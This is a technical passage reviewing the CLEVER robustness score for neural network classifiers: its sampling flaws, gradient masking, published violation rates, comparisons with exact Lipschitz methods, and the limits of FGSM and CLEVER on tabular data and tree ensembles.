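In a ball of radius 5, the gradient's size is 1 + u/5, which ranges from 0 to 2. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, so a radius of 2.5 is guaranteed safe. The actual minimum adversarial distance is 3.66.

If we sample this ball uniformly in 3,072 dimensions, almost all of each point's displacement is in other directions, so u is typically about 0.09 above or below zero. The largest gradient among 512,000 samples would be about 1.09, and a reverse Weibull fit would typically put the end-point near 1.1. The score would then be about 4.5, well above the true distance of 3.66.

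This margin is smooth, and its maxima have a reverse Weibull limit, but that limit applies only to batches far larger than 1,024. Fewer than one point in 10¹⁹⁰ has a gradient larger than 1.5, so no practical number of samples would bring the estimate close to 2.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that sampling also fails if a network first rounds its input, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere. In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes ignoring the rounding step when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks.

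### How the published code draws points

The code Weng and Zhang released samples differently from the algorithm. By default, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* starts with random changes whose ℓ2 size is about 1 and multiplies each by a random factor between 0 and 3. The distances from the image are therefore spread roughly evenly between 0 and 3 instead of clustering near 5.

Drawing distances from the center evenly doesn't sample a ball uniformly, because the outer parts contain more volume. Karl Sims' *How to generate random points in N-dimensional spheres* corrects for this in a circle by using the square root of a random number between 0 and 1 as the distance. In d dimensions, the correction is the d-th root, which for 3,072 dimensions puts almost every point near the surface.

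The code's method may well work better for CLEVER than uniform sampling. About a sixth of its points lie within 0.5 of the image, so it would sample the steep inner region in the example above. It doesn't help with the problem of direction, because points closer to the image have moved even less in any particular direction.

Other choices in the code also affect the score:

- **Norms:** when a user samples from an ℓ∞ ball, its radius is 0.1, and for ℓ1 the random factor runs from 0 to 30. The default ℓ2 points also supply the gradients for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ scores, so an ℓ∞ score may come from points that nobody drew from an ℓ∞ ball.
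- **Clipping:** the models expect pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, and the code clips every sampled image to that range. The Lipschitz bound still holds for valid images, because every point on a straight line between two valid images is also valid. But when a pixel is already pure black or white, clipping cancels about half of the random changes to it. On an image made up entirely of such pixels, the sampled points end up about 30% closer to the original.
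- **Logits:** the code takes gradients of the logits instead of the probabilities, which avoids the saturation that can defeat FGSM.
- **The cap:** *clever.py* divides the margin by the end-point but doesn't limit the result to R.

Without the cap, a score can exceed the sampling radius and so cover a region that was never sampled. The highest average ℓ2 score that Weng and colleagues report is 3.31, for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs and the least likely class as target. This is within their stated radius of 5 but beyond the code's default of 3. They may have used different settings for the paper, so the released code doesn't show which radius they used for that score.

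A newer implementation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, has no default radius, batch size or number of batches, so users must choose them. By default, it starts the Weibull fit from a single shape of 1, although Weng and Zhang used seven starting shapes because a poor one could lead to a bad fit.

The toolbox also draws its batches from a shared pool, by default ten times the size of one batch. Release notes reposted by Safety CLI describe a change that computes all the pool's gradients once, before the batches begin, to reduce the running time. With batches of 1,024, the pool contains 10,240 points, compared with 512,000 in the original settings. Each batch has about a one in ten chance of including the steepest point in the pool, so around 50 of 500 maxima would be the same number. This violates extreme value theory's assumption that the maxima are independent.

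Two CLEVER scores are comparable only if they use the same norm, radius, number of samples and software. Readers cannot reproduce a score if the paper omits these details.

### Computing time

Weng and colleagues measured the time for one batch of 1,024 gradients on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time. The time for a full score follows by multiplication:

| Network | One batch (seconds) | 50 batches (minutes) | 500 batches (minutes) |
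|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 | 2.4 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 42 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 74 |

These times are for one image and one rival class. Scoring 100 images against three targets each on all three networks, as Weng and colleagues did, would take about 29 days on a single card at full settings. An untargeted score for one image on ResNet-50, which covers 999 rival classes, would also take about 29 days. Current hardware is much faster, but the score still requires the same number of gradients.

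CLEVER takes less computation than exact verification, but a full targeted score takes about a thousand times as many gradients as the strong PGD test that Wong and colleagues used.

Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500. They recommend starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing. The exception was the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose score kept changing as they added batches. Its fits had also passed the goodness-of-fit test least often.

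Doubling the number of samples is a useful check on random error, but a stable score can still be wrong. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, doubling would typically raise the largest sampled gradient by less than 0.01, while the true maximum would still be almost twice as large.

### The second-order score

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the margin could fall at its steepest rate all the way from the image. *On Extensions of CLEVER* replaces it with a bound based on the margin's slope at the image and a limit on how quickly that slope can change.

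Let γ be the margin at the image, b the size of its gradient there, and a the greatest curvature of the margin anywhere in the ball. Curvature here means the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A change of size t can lower the margin by at most bt + at²/2. Setting this equal to γ and solving for t gives a safe radius of

min((−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R).

An earlier example had the margin 1 − 0.1s − 0.2s², which reaches zero at s = 2. Here γ = 1, b = 0.1 and a = 0.4, so the formula gives exactly 2 if R is large enough. The Lipschitz bound gives at most 1.46 for any R.

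The improvement is smaller when the margin's fall slows as the input moves away, because the formula assumes that curvature always steepens the fall. For the margin (s − 2)(s − 6)/12, which also first reaches zero at s = 2, the second-order bound is 1.29 and the best Lipschitz bound is 1.16.

The second-order bound applies only to networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid. A ReLU network has no second derivative where two linear pieces meet.

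The margin and gradient at the image are exact, so only *a* needs to be estimated. At each sampled point, the algorithm finds the Hessian's norm by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling the result. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, as before. The resulting score is still an estimate, with the same sampling problems as the original. It also takes more computation per point, since the released code allows up to 500 rounds of power iteration.

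When the strongest curvature at a point is upward, that code departs from the formula and searches for the strongest downward curvature instead, because upward curvature can't reduce the margin.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* compares the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network with 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It computes both with 100 batches of 200 points and the ℓ2 norm.

| Target class | Mean first-order score | Mean second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score (%) |
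|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46 |

The second-order score was usually higher for the runner-up class, which tends to be the closest rival. One likely reason is that the curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so it has little effect over a short distance and much more over a long one.

The two scores have similar averages, from which Weng, Zhang and their co-authors conclude that the scores agree, but they agree much less well on individual images. For runner-up targets, the second-order score was on average 58% higher than the first-order score on the images where it was higher, and the first-order score was on average 77% higher on the rest.

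An evaluator could safely report the larger radius for each image if both underlying bounds were exact. Because the scores are estimates, choosing the larger one also tends to favour the score that overestimates its bound by more.

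## Whether CLEVER scores are really lower bounds

A CLEVER score is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance if its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant is at least the average rate at which the margin falls between the input and the nearest adversarial example. The true constant is usually larger than that average, so sampling can miss the steepest gradient and still give a lower bound, as long as the estimate doesn't fall below the average.

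### A margin with a steep strip

Suppose the margin is 1 at the input and depends only on the distance moved in one direction. It falls with a slope of 0.5 up to a distance of 1, then with a slope of 20 over the next 0.05, and then stays flat. The margin is 0.5 at a distance of 1 and reaches zero after another 0.025, so the minimum adversarial distance is 1.025. The average slope up to that point is about 0.98.

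| How the evaluator finds the slope | Slope | Radius | Compared with 1.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum within a distance of 2 | 20 | 0.05 | Safe, but about 20 times too small |
| Samples within 2 that miss the strip | 0.5 | 2 | Unsafe, almost twice too large |
| Exact maximum within a distance of 1 | 0.5 | 1 (capped) | Safe and very close |

The chance that a sample misses the strip depends on the sample size and the number of features. If the input has a single feature that can move by up to 2 in either direction, the strip covers 1.25% of the range. A sample of 25 points misses it 73% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 almost never does. If the steep direction is one of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a uniform sample of any practical size from the ball would miss the strip.

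Averages can hide both kinds of error. If two images have the same margin, and the samples hit the strip for the first but miss it for the second, their scores are 0.05 and 2. The mean, 1.025, equals the true distance, although the first score is far too low and the second far too high.

### The original evidence

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores on 11 networks with the distances reached by two attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack and an iterative version of FGSM. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so each attack distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Any score above the attack distance is too high to be a lower bound, and some scores below it may be too high as well, because a closer adversarial example may exist. The share of scores that aren't lower bounds is therefore at least the share above the attack distance.

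For each of three ImageNet networks, they measured the percentage of 100 images whose ℓ2 CLEVER score exceeded the size of the perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Inception-v3 | 25 | 23 | 15 |

CLEVER scores were demonstrably wrong less than 5% of the time on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but up to a quarter of the time on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the wrong scores on Inception-v3 were only a little too high.

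The iterative FGSM attack found no violations, but its adversarial examples were much further from the original inputs. On ResNet-50 with random targets, their average ℓ2 distance was 2.098, compared with 0.647 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A weak attack makes a lower bound look reliable because it misses closer adversarial examples, which is also why it makes a classifier look robust.

The two attacks also found no violations of the bound under ℓ∞. The average scores were 0.001 to 0.003, well below the average attack distances of 0.006 to 0.031. But the smallest budget that Weng and colleagues tried for iterative FGSM was 0.01, and the attack's average distances on these networks were 0.010 to 0.015, so it may have had little chance to find closer examples.

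For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the paper reports average scores but no violation rates. Most averages are below the attack distances. In the ℓ2 table, however, the average score is above the average distance from Carlini and Wagner's attack in five of 33 cases:

| Network | Target class | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
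| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, MLP | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In each of these cases, at least some individual scores must be too high. Only the bounded-ReLU network's score kept changing as Weng and colleagues added batches, so more samples might have helped there.

The two MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, here with one hidden layer) are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, the MLP's average score is about the same for every target, at 0.620 for the least likely class, 0.597 for a random one and 0.599 for the runner-up. Yet the attack distance falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up. The runner-up has the smallest margin by definition, so the sampled gradients would have to shrink by almost exactly the same proportion as the margin to keep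 the scores level.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a more natural pattern for another MNIST network with one hidden layer. Its average scores rise from 0.81 for the runner-up class to 1.28 for a random class and 1.67 for the least likely class. The original MLP experiment may therefore contain an error, though nothing in the CLEVER paper confirms this.

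Weng and colleagues also take the small gaps between scores and attack distances as a sign that Carlini and Wagner's attack is nearly optimal. This argument is circular because it works only if the scores are true lower bounds.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Ian Goodfellow gave a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He considered an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added first step that rounds each input feature up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels. On 8-bit images, the rounding removes almost no information, so the network stays about as vulnerable. But its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is zero, which makes the margin look constant, so the algorithm returns the largest score it allows, R.

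The Lipschitz bound doesn't apply to a function with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as we like.

For CLEVER to miss the ramps, though, they would have to fill well under a billionth of each step. A full run on a CIFAR-10 image draws about 1.6 billion pixel values, and a single one on a ramp is enough to produce a nonzero gradient. In Goodfellow's illustration, the ramps fill a fifth of each step, which would lower an image's score instead of raising it. About a fifth of the pixels would lie on ramps five times as steep as the original function, which would multiply the gradient's ℓ2 norm by about √5 and cut the score by more than half.

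For most pixel values, 32-bit numbers can't represent ramps narrow enough for CLEVER to miss, so on a computer such ramps would turn back into jumps. Goodfellow argues more generally that because computers store numbers with finite precision, any function that isn't constant changes in jumps, so no real network strictly satisfies the conditions of CLEVER's theory.

Taken literally, this objection is too broad, because it would also apply to most robustness proofs that assume exact arithmetic. Automatic differentiation software applies the rules of calculus to each layer and usually returns a sensible gradient despite rounding. Goodfellow's example of a saturated sigmoid unit is more worrying. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and the computed gradient through that unit is then zero.

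Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His most important point is that CLEVER fails silently, because an evaluator can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust or its gradients are useless. Anyone who checks the sampled gradients will notice if they are all zero, but gradients that are merely much too small look the same as those of a smooth, robust network.

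### The reply: a substitute gradient

Weng and colleagues reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an evaluator can handle the staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues' method of ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 points. In one test, they reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 before classification. In another, they compressed each image as a JPEG at 75% quality. The average ℓ2 scores were:

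| Input transformation | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduction to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The reduction to 3 bits would have pushed the scores towards their maximum without the substitute gradient. With it, the scores under both transformations were 19% to 28% lower than the plain network's. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the network intrinsically more robust.

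The substitute gradient gives a plausible score, but not a lower bound for the network with the rounding step. Suppose an image has one pixel, measured in grey levels, and the reduction to 3 bits rounds it down to a multiple of 32. Let the margin be 10 − 0.5h, where h is the rounded value. A pixel of 31 rounds to 0, so the margin is 10. The substitute slope is 0.5, which gives a score of 20 grey levels. But raising the pixel by one level, to 32, changes the rounded value to 32 and the margin to −6, so the score is 20 times the true distance.

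The DenseNet experiment also can't show whether the scores are low enough to be lower bounds. Weng and colleagues report average distances of 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on the three targets. All the average scores are below these distances, but they report no violation rates and no separate attack distances for the two transformations.

Their reply contains three further arguments, which are weaker:

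- **Logits:** they compute gradients from the logits, which they say avoids the saturation of sigmoid units. This avoids saturation in the final softmax, but sigmoid units inside the network can still saturate.
- **Random points:** sampling many points around the image may escape a region where the gradient is misleading. This is reasonable if the region is small, but a staircase is flat almost everywhere.
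- **Black-box access:** they argue that Goodfellow's concern applies to attackers who must estimate gradients from the network's outputs. However, the exact derivative of a staircase is also zero almost everywhere, so full access helps only an evaluator who knows to replace that step.

The reply therefore answers the objection about visible rounding steps, at least for getting a usable gradient. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is blocking the gradient and can remove it. The objection about silent failure still stands, because users can't replace a step without knowing that it causes a problem. The steep-strip example has no step to replace, since every gradient is correct and the error comes from sampling in the wrong places.

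### Violation rates on CIFAR-10

Siedel and colleagues ran the most direct independent test, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They used three networks of similar design: one with standard training, one trained on randomly distorted images ("augmented" below), and one with adversarial training. For each image, they ran two attacks and kept the smaller distance as the upper bound. They set CLEVER's sampling radius to the largest attack distance for any image and ran the calculations on a P100 data-centre graphics card.

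The ℓ2 results were as follows, with violations as a percentage of the scored images and running times for the whole set.

| Network | Points per batch × batches | Mean score | Violations (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 × 5 | 0.117 | 37.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 20 × 10 | 0.100 | 26.27 | 0.44 |
| Standard | 100 × 50 | 0.099 | 20.34 | 1.91 |
| Standard | 1,024 × 500 | 0.090 | 15.25 | 18.55 |
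| Augmented | 5 × 5 | 0.303 | 36.38 | 0.22 |
| Augmented | 20 × 10 | 0.217 | 25.78 | 0.70 |
| Augmented | 100 × 50 | 0.174 | 18.50 | 3.21 |
| Augmented | 1,024 × 500 | 0.161 | 17.46 | 32.48 |
| Adversarially trained | 1,024 × 500 | 0.402 | 13.88 | 31.28 |

Every mean score in the table is below the mean attack distance for its network, which was 0.146 for the standard network, 0.305 for the augmented one and 1.778 for the adversarially trained one. Yet even at the original paper's settings, between 14% and 17% of the individual scores were above the attack distance. Taking more samples reduced this violation rate, but with diminishing returns. For the augmented network, the last increase took ten times as long and lowered the rate by only one percentage point.

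The running times also suggest that these were not really the original settings. Going from 100 × 50 to 1,024 × 500 should require about 100 times as many gradients, but the time rose only about tenfold. Siedel and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for their attacks. If they also used it for CLEVER, its shared pool of points grew about tenfold too, from 1,000 to 10,240, which fits the timings. In that case, the original sampling might have produced somewhat fewer violations.

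Another possible problem is the treatment of misclassified images. Siedel and colleagues plot these at a distance of zero, but don't say whether their mean distances include these zeros. The violation rates seem to exclude misclassified images, since all four rates for each network match whole numbers of violations out of a single total, 472 images for the standard network and 481 for the augmented one. For example, 72 out of 472 is 15.25%, and 84 out of 481 is 17.46%.

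If the mean distances include the zeros, removing them would raise the standard network's mean from 0.146 to 0.155 and the augmented network's from 0.305 to 0.317. These increases of 6% and 4% are too small to affect the conclusions. The increase could be larger for the adversarially trained network, which misclassified more images.

### Other norms and the choice of attack

The worst results were the augmented network's under ℓ∞, where 54% of its scores were too high to be lower bounds, compared with about 15% of the standard network's. The augmented network's mean score was 0.0128, above its mean attack distance of 0.0102. Excluding any zero distances would raise that mean distance only to 0.0106.

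Under ℓ1, the scores for the standard network had the opposite problem of being too low. Their mean was 0.18, compared with an attack distance of 3.66, and many were zero. A score of zero is always a valid lower bound, but it provides no information about the network.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that CLEVER did badly on the augmented network because its training included random noise. Such training may smooth the network at typical random points, which CLEVER samples, while leaving steep directions for an attacker to find. This fits the steep-strip example, but the researchers tested only one network of this kind and didn't measure its gradients along the directions of attack.

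These ℓ∞ results contrast sharply with those of the original paper, which found no violations. The networks differ, but so does the quality of the attacks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues report untargeted attack distances of 0.195 under ℓ2 and 0.018 under ℓ∞. Siedel and colleagues' standard network has a similar ℓ2 distance, 0.146, but an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.0052. The older ℓ∞ attacks were probably weak enough to miss even large violations.

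Finding a good upper bound was harder than Siedel and colleagues expected, because many of the toolbox's attacks were poor at finding the smallest harmful change:

- The PGD variants and AutoAttack kept going after the answer had changed and used the full budget, so they couldn't measure a minimum distance.
- DeepFool, an attack designed to find small changes, often produced large ones. So did NewtonFool, a related attack.
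- The toolbox has a metric called Empirical Robustness that is meant to stop attacks early, but it worked only with iterative FGSM, and the resulting distances were not competitive.

Their own solution was to repeat a one-step PGD attack with very small steps, 0.0003 for ℓ∞ and 0.005 for ℓ2, until the answer changed. On 20 images, this was the best attack on average under ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner's attack was better under ℓ2, but took about 40 times as long. For ℓ1, an attack called EAD was clearly the best. These findings apply to one version of one toolbox, and the defects may lie in its code rather than in the attacks.

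Researchers have recently examined this problem more closely. Scionis and colleagues, for example, judge attacks by how well they estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against the budget. Anyone reporting a violation rate should always name the attack used, since a better attack can only raise the rate.

Siedel and colleagues propose setting CLEVER's sampling radius to each image's own attack distance, so that no samples are needlessly far from the image. This might well improve the scores. But the algorithm caps every score at the sampling radius, so no score could exceed the attack distance, and the violation rate would be zero even if every score were above the true minimum distance.

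The same cap already affects the 4% of images for which the attacks on the adversarially trained network failed. These images were assigned a distance equal to the sampling radius, so none of them could count as a violation.

### Comparison with proved bounds and exact distances

An exact verifier gives a better test than an attack, but only on small networks. Weng and colleagues made this comparison in the paper that introduced Fast-Lin, the linear relaxation method. They used two MNIST networks with 20 units per layer and calculated exact ℓ∞ distances with Reluplex, an early exact verifier. These are averages over 100 images:

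| Network and target | Fast-Lin (proved) | CLEVER | Exact distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| Two layers, random | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| Two layers, least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
| Three layers, runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| Three layers, random | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
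| Three layers, least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

This is CLEVER's best result. Its average score was always between 53% and 57% of the exact distance, closer than Fast-Lin's proved bound. The attack distances were 4% to 19% too large, so an attack could miss some violations even on these tiny networks. The paper reports only averages, so it doesn't show whether every individual score was a lower bound.

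The ℓ2 results are less favourable. Weng and colleagues also computed a slower proved bound by solving a linear relaxation at every layer. In four of the six ℓ2 comparisons on these networks, this bound was higher on average than the CLEVER score, which makes the estimate of little use in those cases. For the two-layer network and the runner-up class, the proved radius was 0.564 and the CLEVER score was 0.462.

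On larger networks, the proved bounds were too loose to check the scores. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer and random targets, the average proved ℓ2 radius was 0.041, the average CLEVER score was 0.586 and the average attack distance was 0.764. The true average could be anywhere between 0.041 and 0.764, so the score could be a good lower bound or a serious overestimate. Weng and colleagues correctly describe CLEVER in this paper as an estimate without certificates.

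### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

CLEVER's weakest step is its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which can be tested separately. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) introduced LipMIP, a method that computes this constant exactly by solving a mixed-integer program. They tested it on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, and on networks trained on synthetic data with ten features.

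| Method | Guarantee | Error on MNIST (%) | Error on synthetic data (%) | Seconds on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Never too high | −42.0 | −32.7 | 0.33 |
| CLEVER | None | −37.0 | +28.5 | 20.6 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69.2 |
| LipLP, a relaxation of LipMIP | Never too low | +39.4 | +362.4 | 0.23 |
| Fast-Lip | Never too low | +63.4 | +388.1 | 0.002 |

On MNIST, fitting a curve to the maxima only reduced the error in the estimated Lipschitz constant from −42% to −37%. A constant that is 37% too low gives a score 59% above the bound that the exact constant would prove. On the synthetic data, the fitted estimate was too high, which would make the score 22% lower than necessary. This second error is safe, but an evaluator can't correct the scores with a fixed safety factor because the errors differ in sign.

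These errors don't contradict the good results on the toy networks. The exact Lipschitz bound can be far below the minimum distance, so a score 59% above the bound may still be below that distance. Underestimating the Lipschitz constant raises the score, which partly offsets the bound's excessive caution. The two errors aren't guaranteed to balance, and they don't in the steep-strip example.

CLEVER was also a poor use of computing time for these small MNIST networks. LipLP took about a hundredth as long and gave a valid certified radius about 28% below the exact Lipschitz bound. Even the exact method took only about three times as long as CLEVER on average, though its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

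Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a close approximation to the local Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network under ℓ1 or ℓ∞. CLEVER is randomised and has no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but the result makes a fast and always reliable replacement unlikely. They also found experimentally that the errors of the estimation methods grew as a network trained, so an apparent change in the Lipschitz constant during training may partly be a change in the error.

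*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports much better agreement on networks fitted to a curve through data points. CLEVER's Lipschitz estimates were on average only about 1% below those of lipDT, a method whose results are guaranteed. The agreement may be better than on MNIST because sampling is much easier with the curve's one input feature than with the 784 of an MNIST image.

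Even there, one estimate was badly wrong. For a network with 3,000 units tracked through training, CLEVER gave a Lipschitz constant of about 127 at one point and below 4 at every other. The spike could have been real, and only comparison with lipDT showed that it was an error. This overestimate would have made the score about 30 times too low, which is safe but could lead someone to reject a sound network.

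### How later papers describe the score

Some authors still present CLEVER as a certificate. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a different robustness metric, lists it among the methods that provide provable lower bounds, along with randomized smoothing. Siedel and colleagues call it a certification approach, although they state that it gives no guarantees.

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) introduces Quad-CLEVER, a score that uses the same local geometry to predict how much computation various attacks will need. The paper is more careful about its claims and explicitly does not present the score as a certified radius. Such a prediction can be useful without being a lower bound, because anyone can test it by running the attacks.

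Some recent work also uses fewer samples. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) computes CLEVER scores from the largest of just 100 sampled gradients per image, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Siedel and colleagues found violations on about 26% of images with a nominal 200 samples. The small radius caps scores at 0.1, which limits how large an error can be, but the score then can't distinguish between networks whose minimum distances are all larger than that.

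## Applying both measures to tabular data

Researchers developed FGSM and CLEVER mainly on images, where every feature is a brightness on the same scale and a small change to a valid image gives another valid image. In a table, one column may hold income in dollars, another the number of previous loans and another a yes/no answer. A norm ball around a row contains many rows that could not exist, and it can leave out changes that an attacker could easily make.

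### Scaling the columns

FGSM moves every feature by the same ε, so the columns need a common scale. A common choice is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.1 then means a tenth of a standard deviation in every column. If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars, the attack changes income by 3,000 dollars, a realistic amount. But it changes a yes/no flag with a standard deviation of 0.3 by 0.03, which is meaningless because the flag can only be 0 or 1.

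A yes/no flag that is "yes" in about one row in ten has a standard deviation of 0.3, so flipping it is a change of 3.3 standardised units. A flag that is "yes" in one row in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so flipping it is a change of 10 units. Standardising therefore makes the rarer flag look three times harder to change, although an attacker may only have to tick a box in either case.

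Scaling each column to run from 0 to 1 has different problems. A single income of 3 million dollars is enough to make an ε of 0.01 allow a change of 30,000 dollars. Flipping a flag is now a change of 1, so no ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) point out in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that when all the features are binary, the minimum ℓ∞ distance is always 1 and therefore uninformative. Categories are usually one-hot encoded, with one 0-or-1 column per option, so switching from one option to another changes two columns, which is an ℓ2 distance of 1.41.

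Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited by what the attacker spends rather than by distance. Their example is a fraudulent 200-dollar payment from an Android phone. We can't use a norm to judge whether switching to an iPhone is a small change, and a fraudster would accept a large change to get a 2,000-dollar payment past the detector. The cost can be in dollars, can vary between features, and can be higher for raising a value than for lowering it. This seems a better model of fraud than a norm, but somebody has to estimate the costs. A lower bound is enough, since a system that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs.

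### How rounding can undo an attack

Suppose a linear model rejects a loan application with a margin of 0.25. The margin falls by 1 for each standardised unit of income and by 2 for each standardised unit of a home-ownership flag. The flag has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the applicant's flag is 0. FGSM at ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, to −0.05, and the model approves the loan.

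But the flag is now 0.03, an impossible value that the norm ball allows. Rounding it back to 0 leaves only the change in income, so the margin returns to 0.15 and the model rejects the loan again. Flipping the flag from 0 to 1 would lower the margin by about 6.7, far more than the attack needs, but the norm ball excludes this change because it is 3.3 units and the budget is 0.1.

Invalid rows are a bigger problem for attacks than for certificates. If an attack finds only an invalid row, it gives no upper bound on the distance to the nearest valid adversarial example. A certificate for the whole ball also covers every valid row inside it, so ignoring the constraints can make the certified radius smaller than necessary but cannot make the certificate false. The same would be true of a CLEVER score if its estimate of the steepest slope were reliable.

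*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) tested FGSM and other attacks on 11 tables, with numerical columns scaled from 0 to 1. On several tables with only numerical features, FGSM succeeded about as often as PGD, so a single step was enough. The altered rows were often implausible, though. At ε = 0.3, nearly all the FGSM examples for Adult, a table of census records, were statistical outliers. This isn't surprising, because if ages range from 20 to 80, an ε of 0.3 is a change of 18 years.

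On tables with both numerical and categorical features, FGSM attacks on neural networks changed most of the numerical features but almost none of the categorical ones. PGD changed about half of the categorical features. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, but its random starting point seems a more likely reason. BIM takes similar steps but starts from the original row, and it also changed almost no categorical features. The gradients for those features were therefore probably zero, which would make PGD's changes to them noise.

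### Decision trees and boosted ensembles

Many tabular classifiers have no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts a row by a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000 dollars, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A random forest combines many trees trained separately. A boosted ensemble, such as one built with the XGBoost software, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The output of all these models changes only where a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

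For the single-test tree above, an applicant who earns 40,100 dollars is 0.0033 standardised units from the threshold, given a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it returns the row unchanged and the accuracy gap is zero at every budget. CLEVER returns its cap R, as it did for Goodfellow's staircase. With R = 5, the score is 1,500 times the true distance. Neither result is evidence of robustness, and neither measure should be reported for a tree.

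An evaluator can search for adversarial examples without gradients. Kantchelian and colleagues describe a greedy attack that tries changes to one feature at a time, keeps the one that moves the score most, and repeats until the prediction flips. They also find the smallest change that flips the prediction exactly, by writing the tree ensemble as a mixed-integer program. Binary variables record the result of each threshold test, and constraints ensure that the input reaches exactly one leaf in every tree and that the total score changes sign.

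On handwritten 2s and 6s, a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest both had error rates of 0.25% or less, yet smaller changes could fool them than any of the other models under every norm tried. The comparison is not quite even, because the smallest changes for a neural network and a support vector machine were found by attacks and may be larger than necessary. But the smallest changes for the linear models were exact, and those models were also harder to fool than the trees.

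Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a boosted ensemble on more than 11 million examples from the greedy attack. It became the hardest model to fool under ℓ0, which counts how many features change, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ0 measure is attractive for tables because it has no units, but here it would have been misleading about robustness under the other norms.

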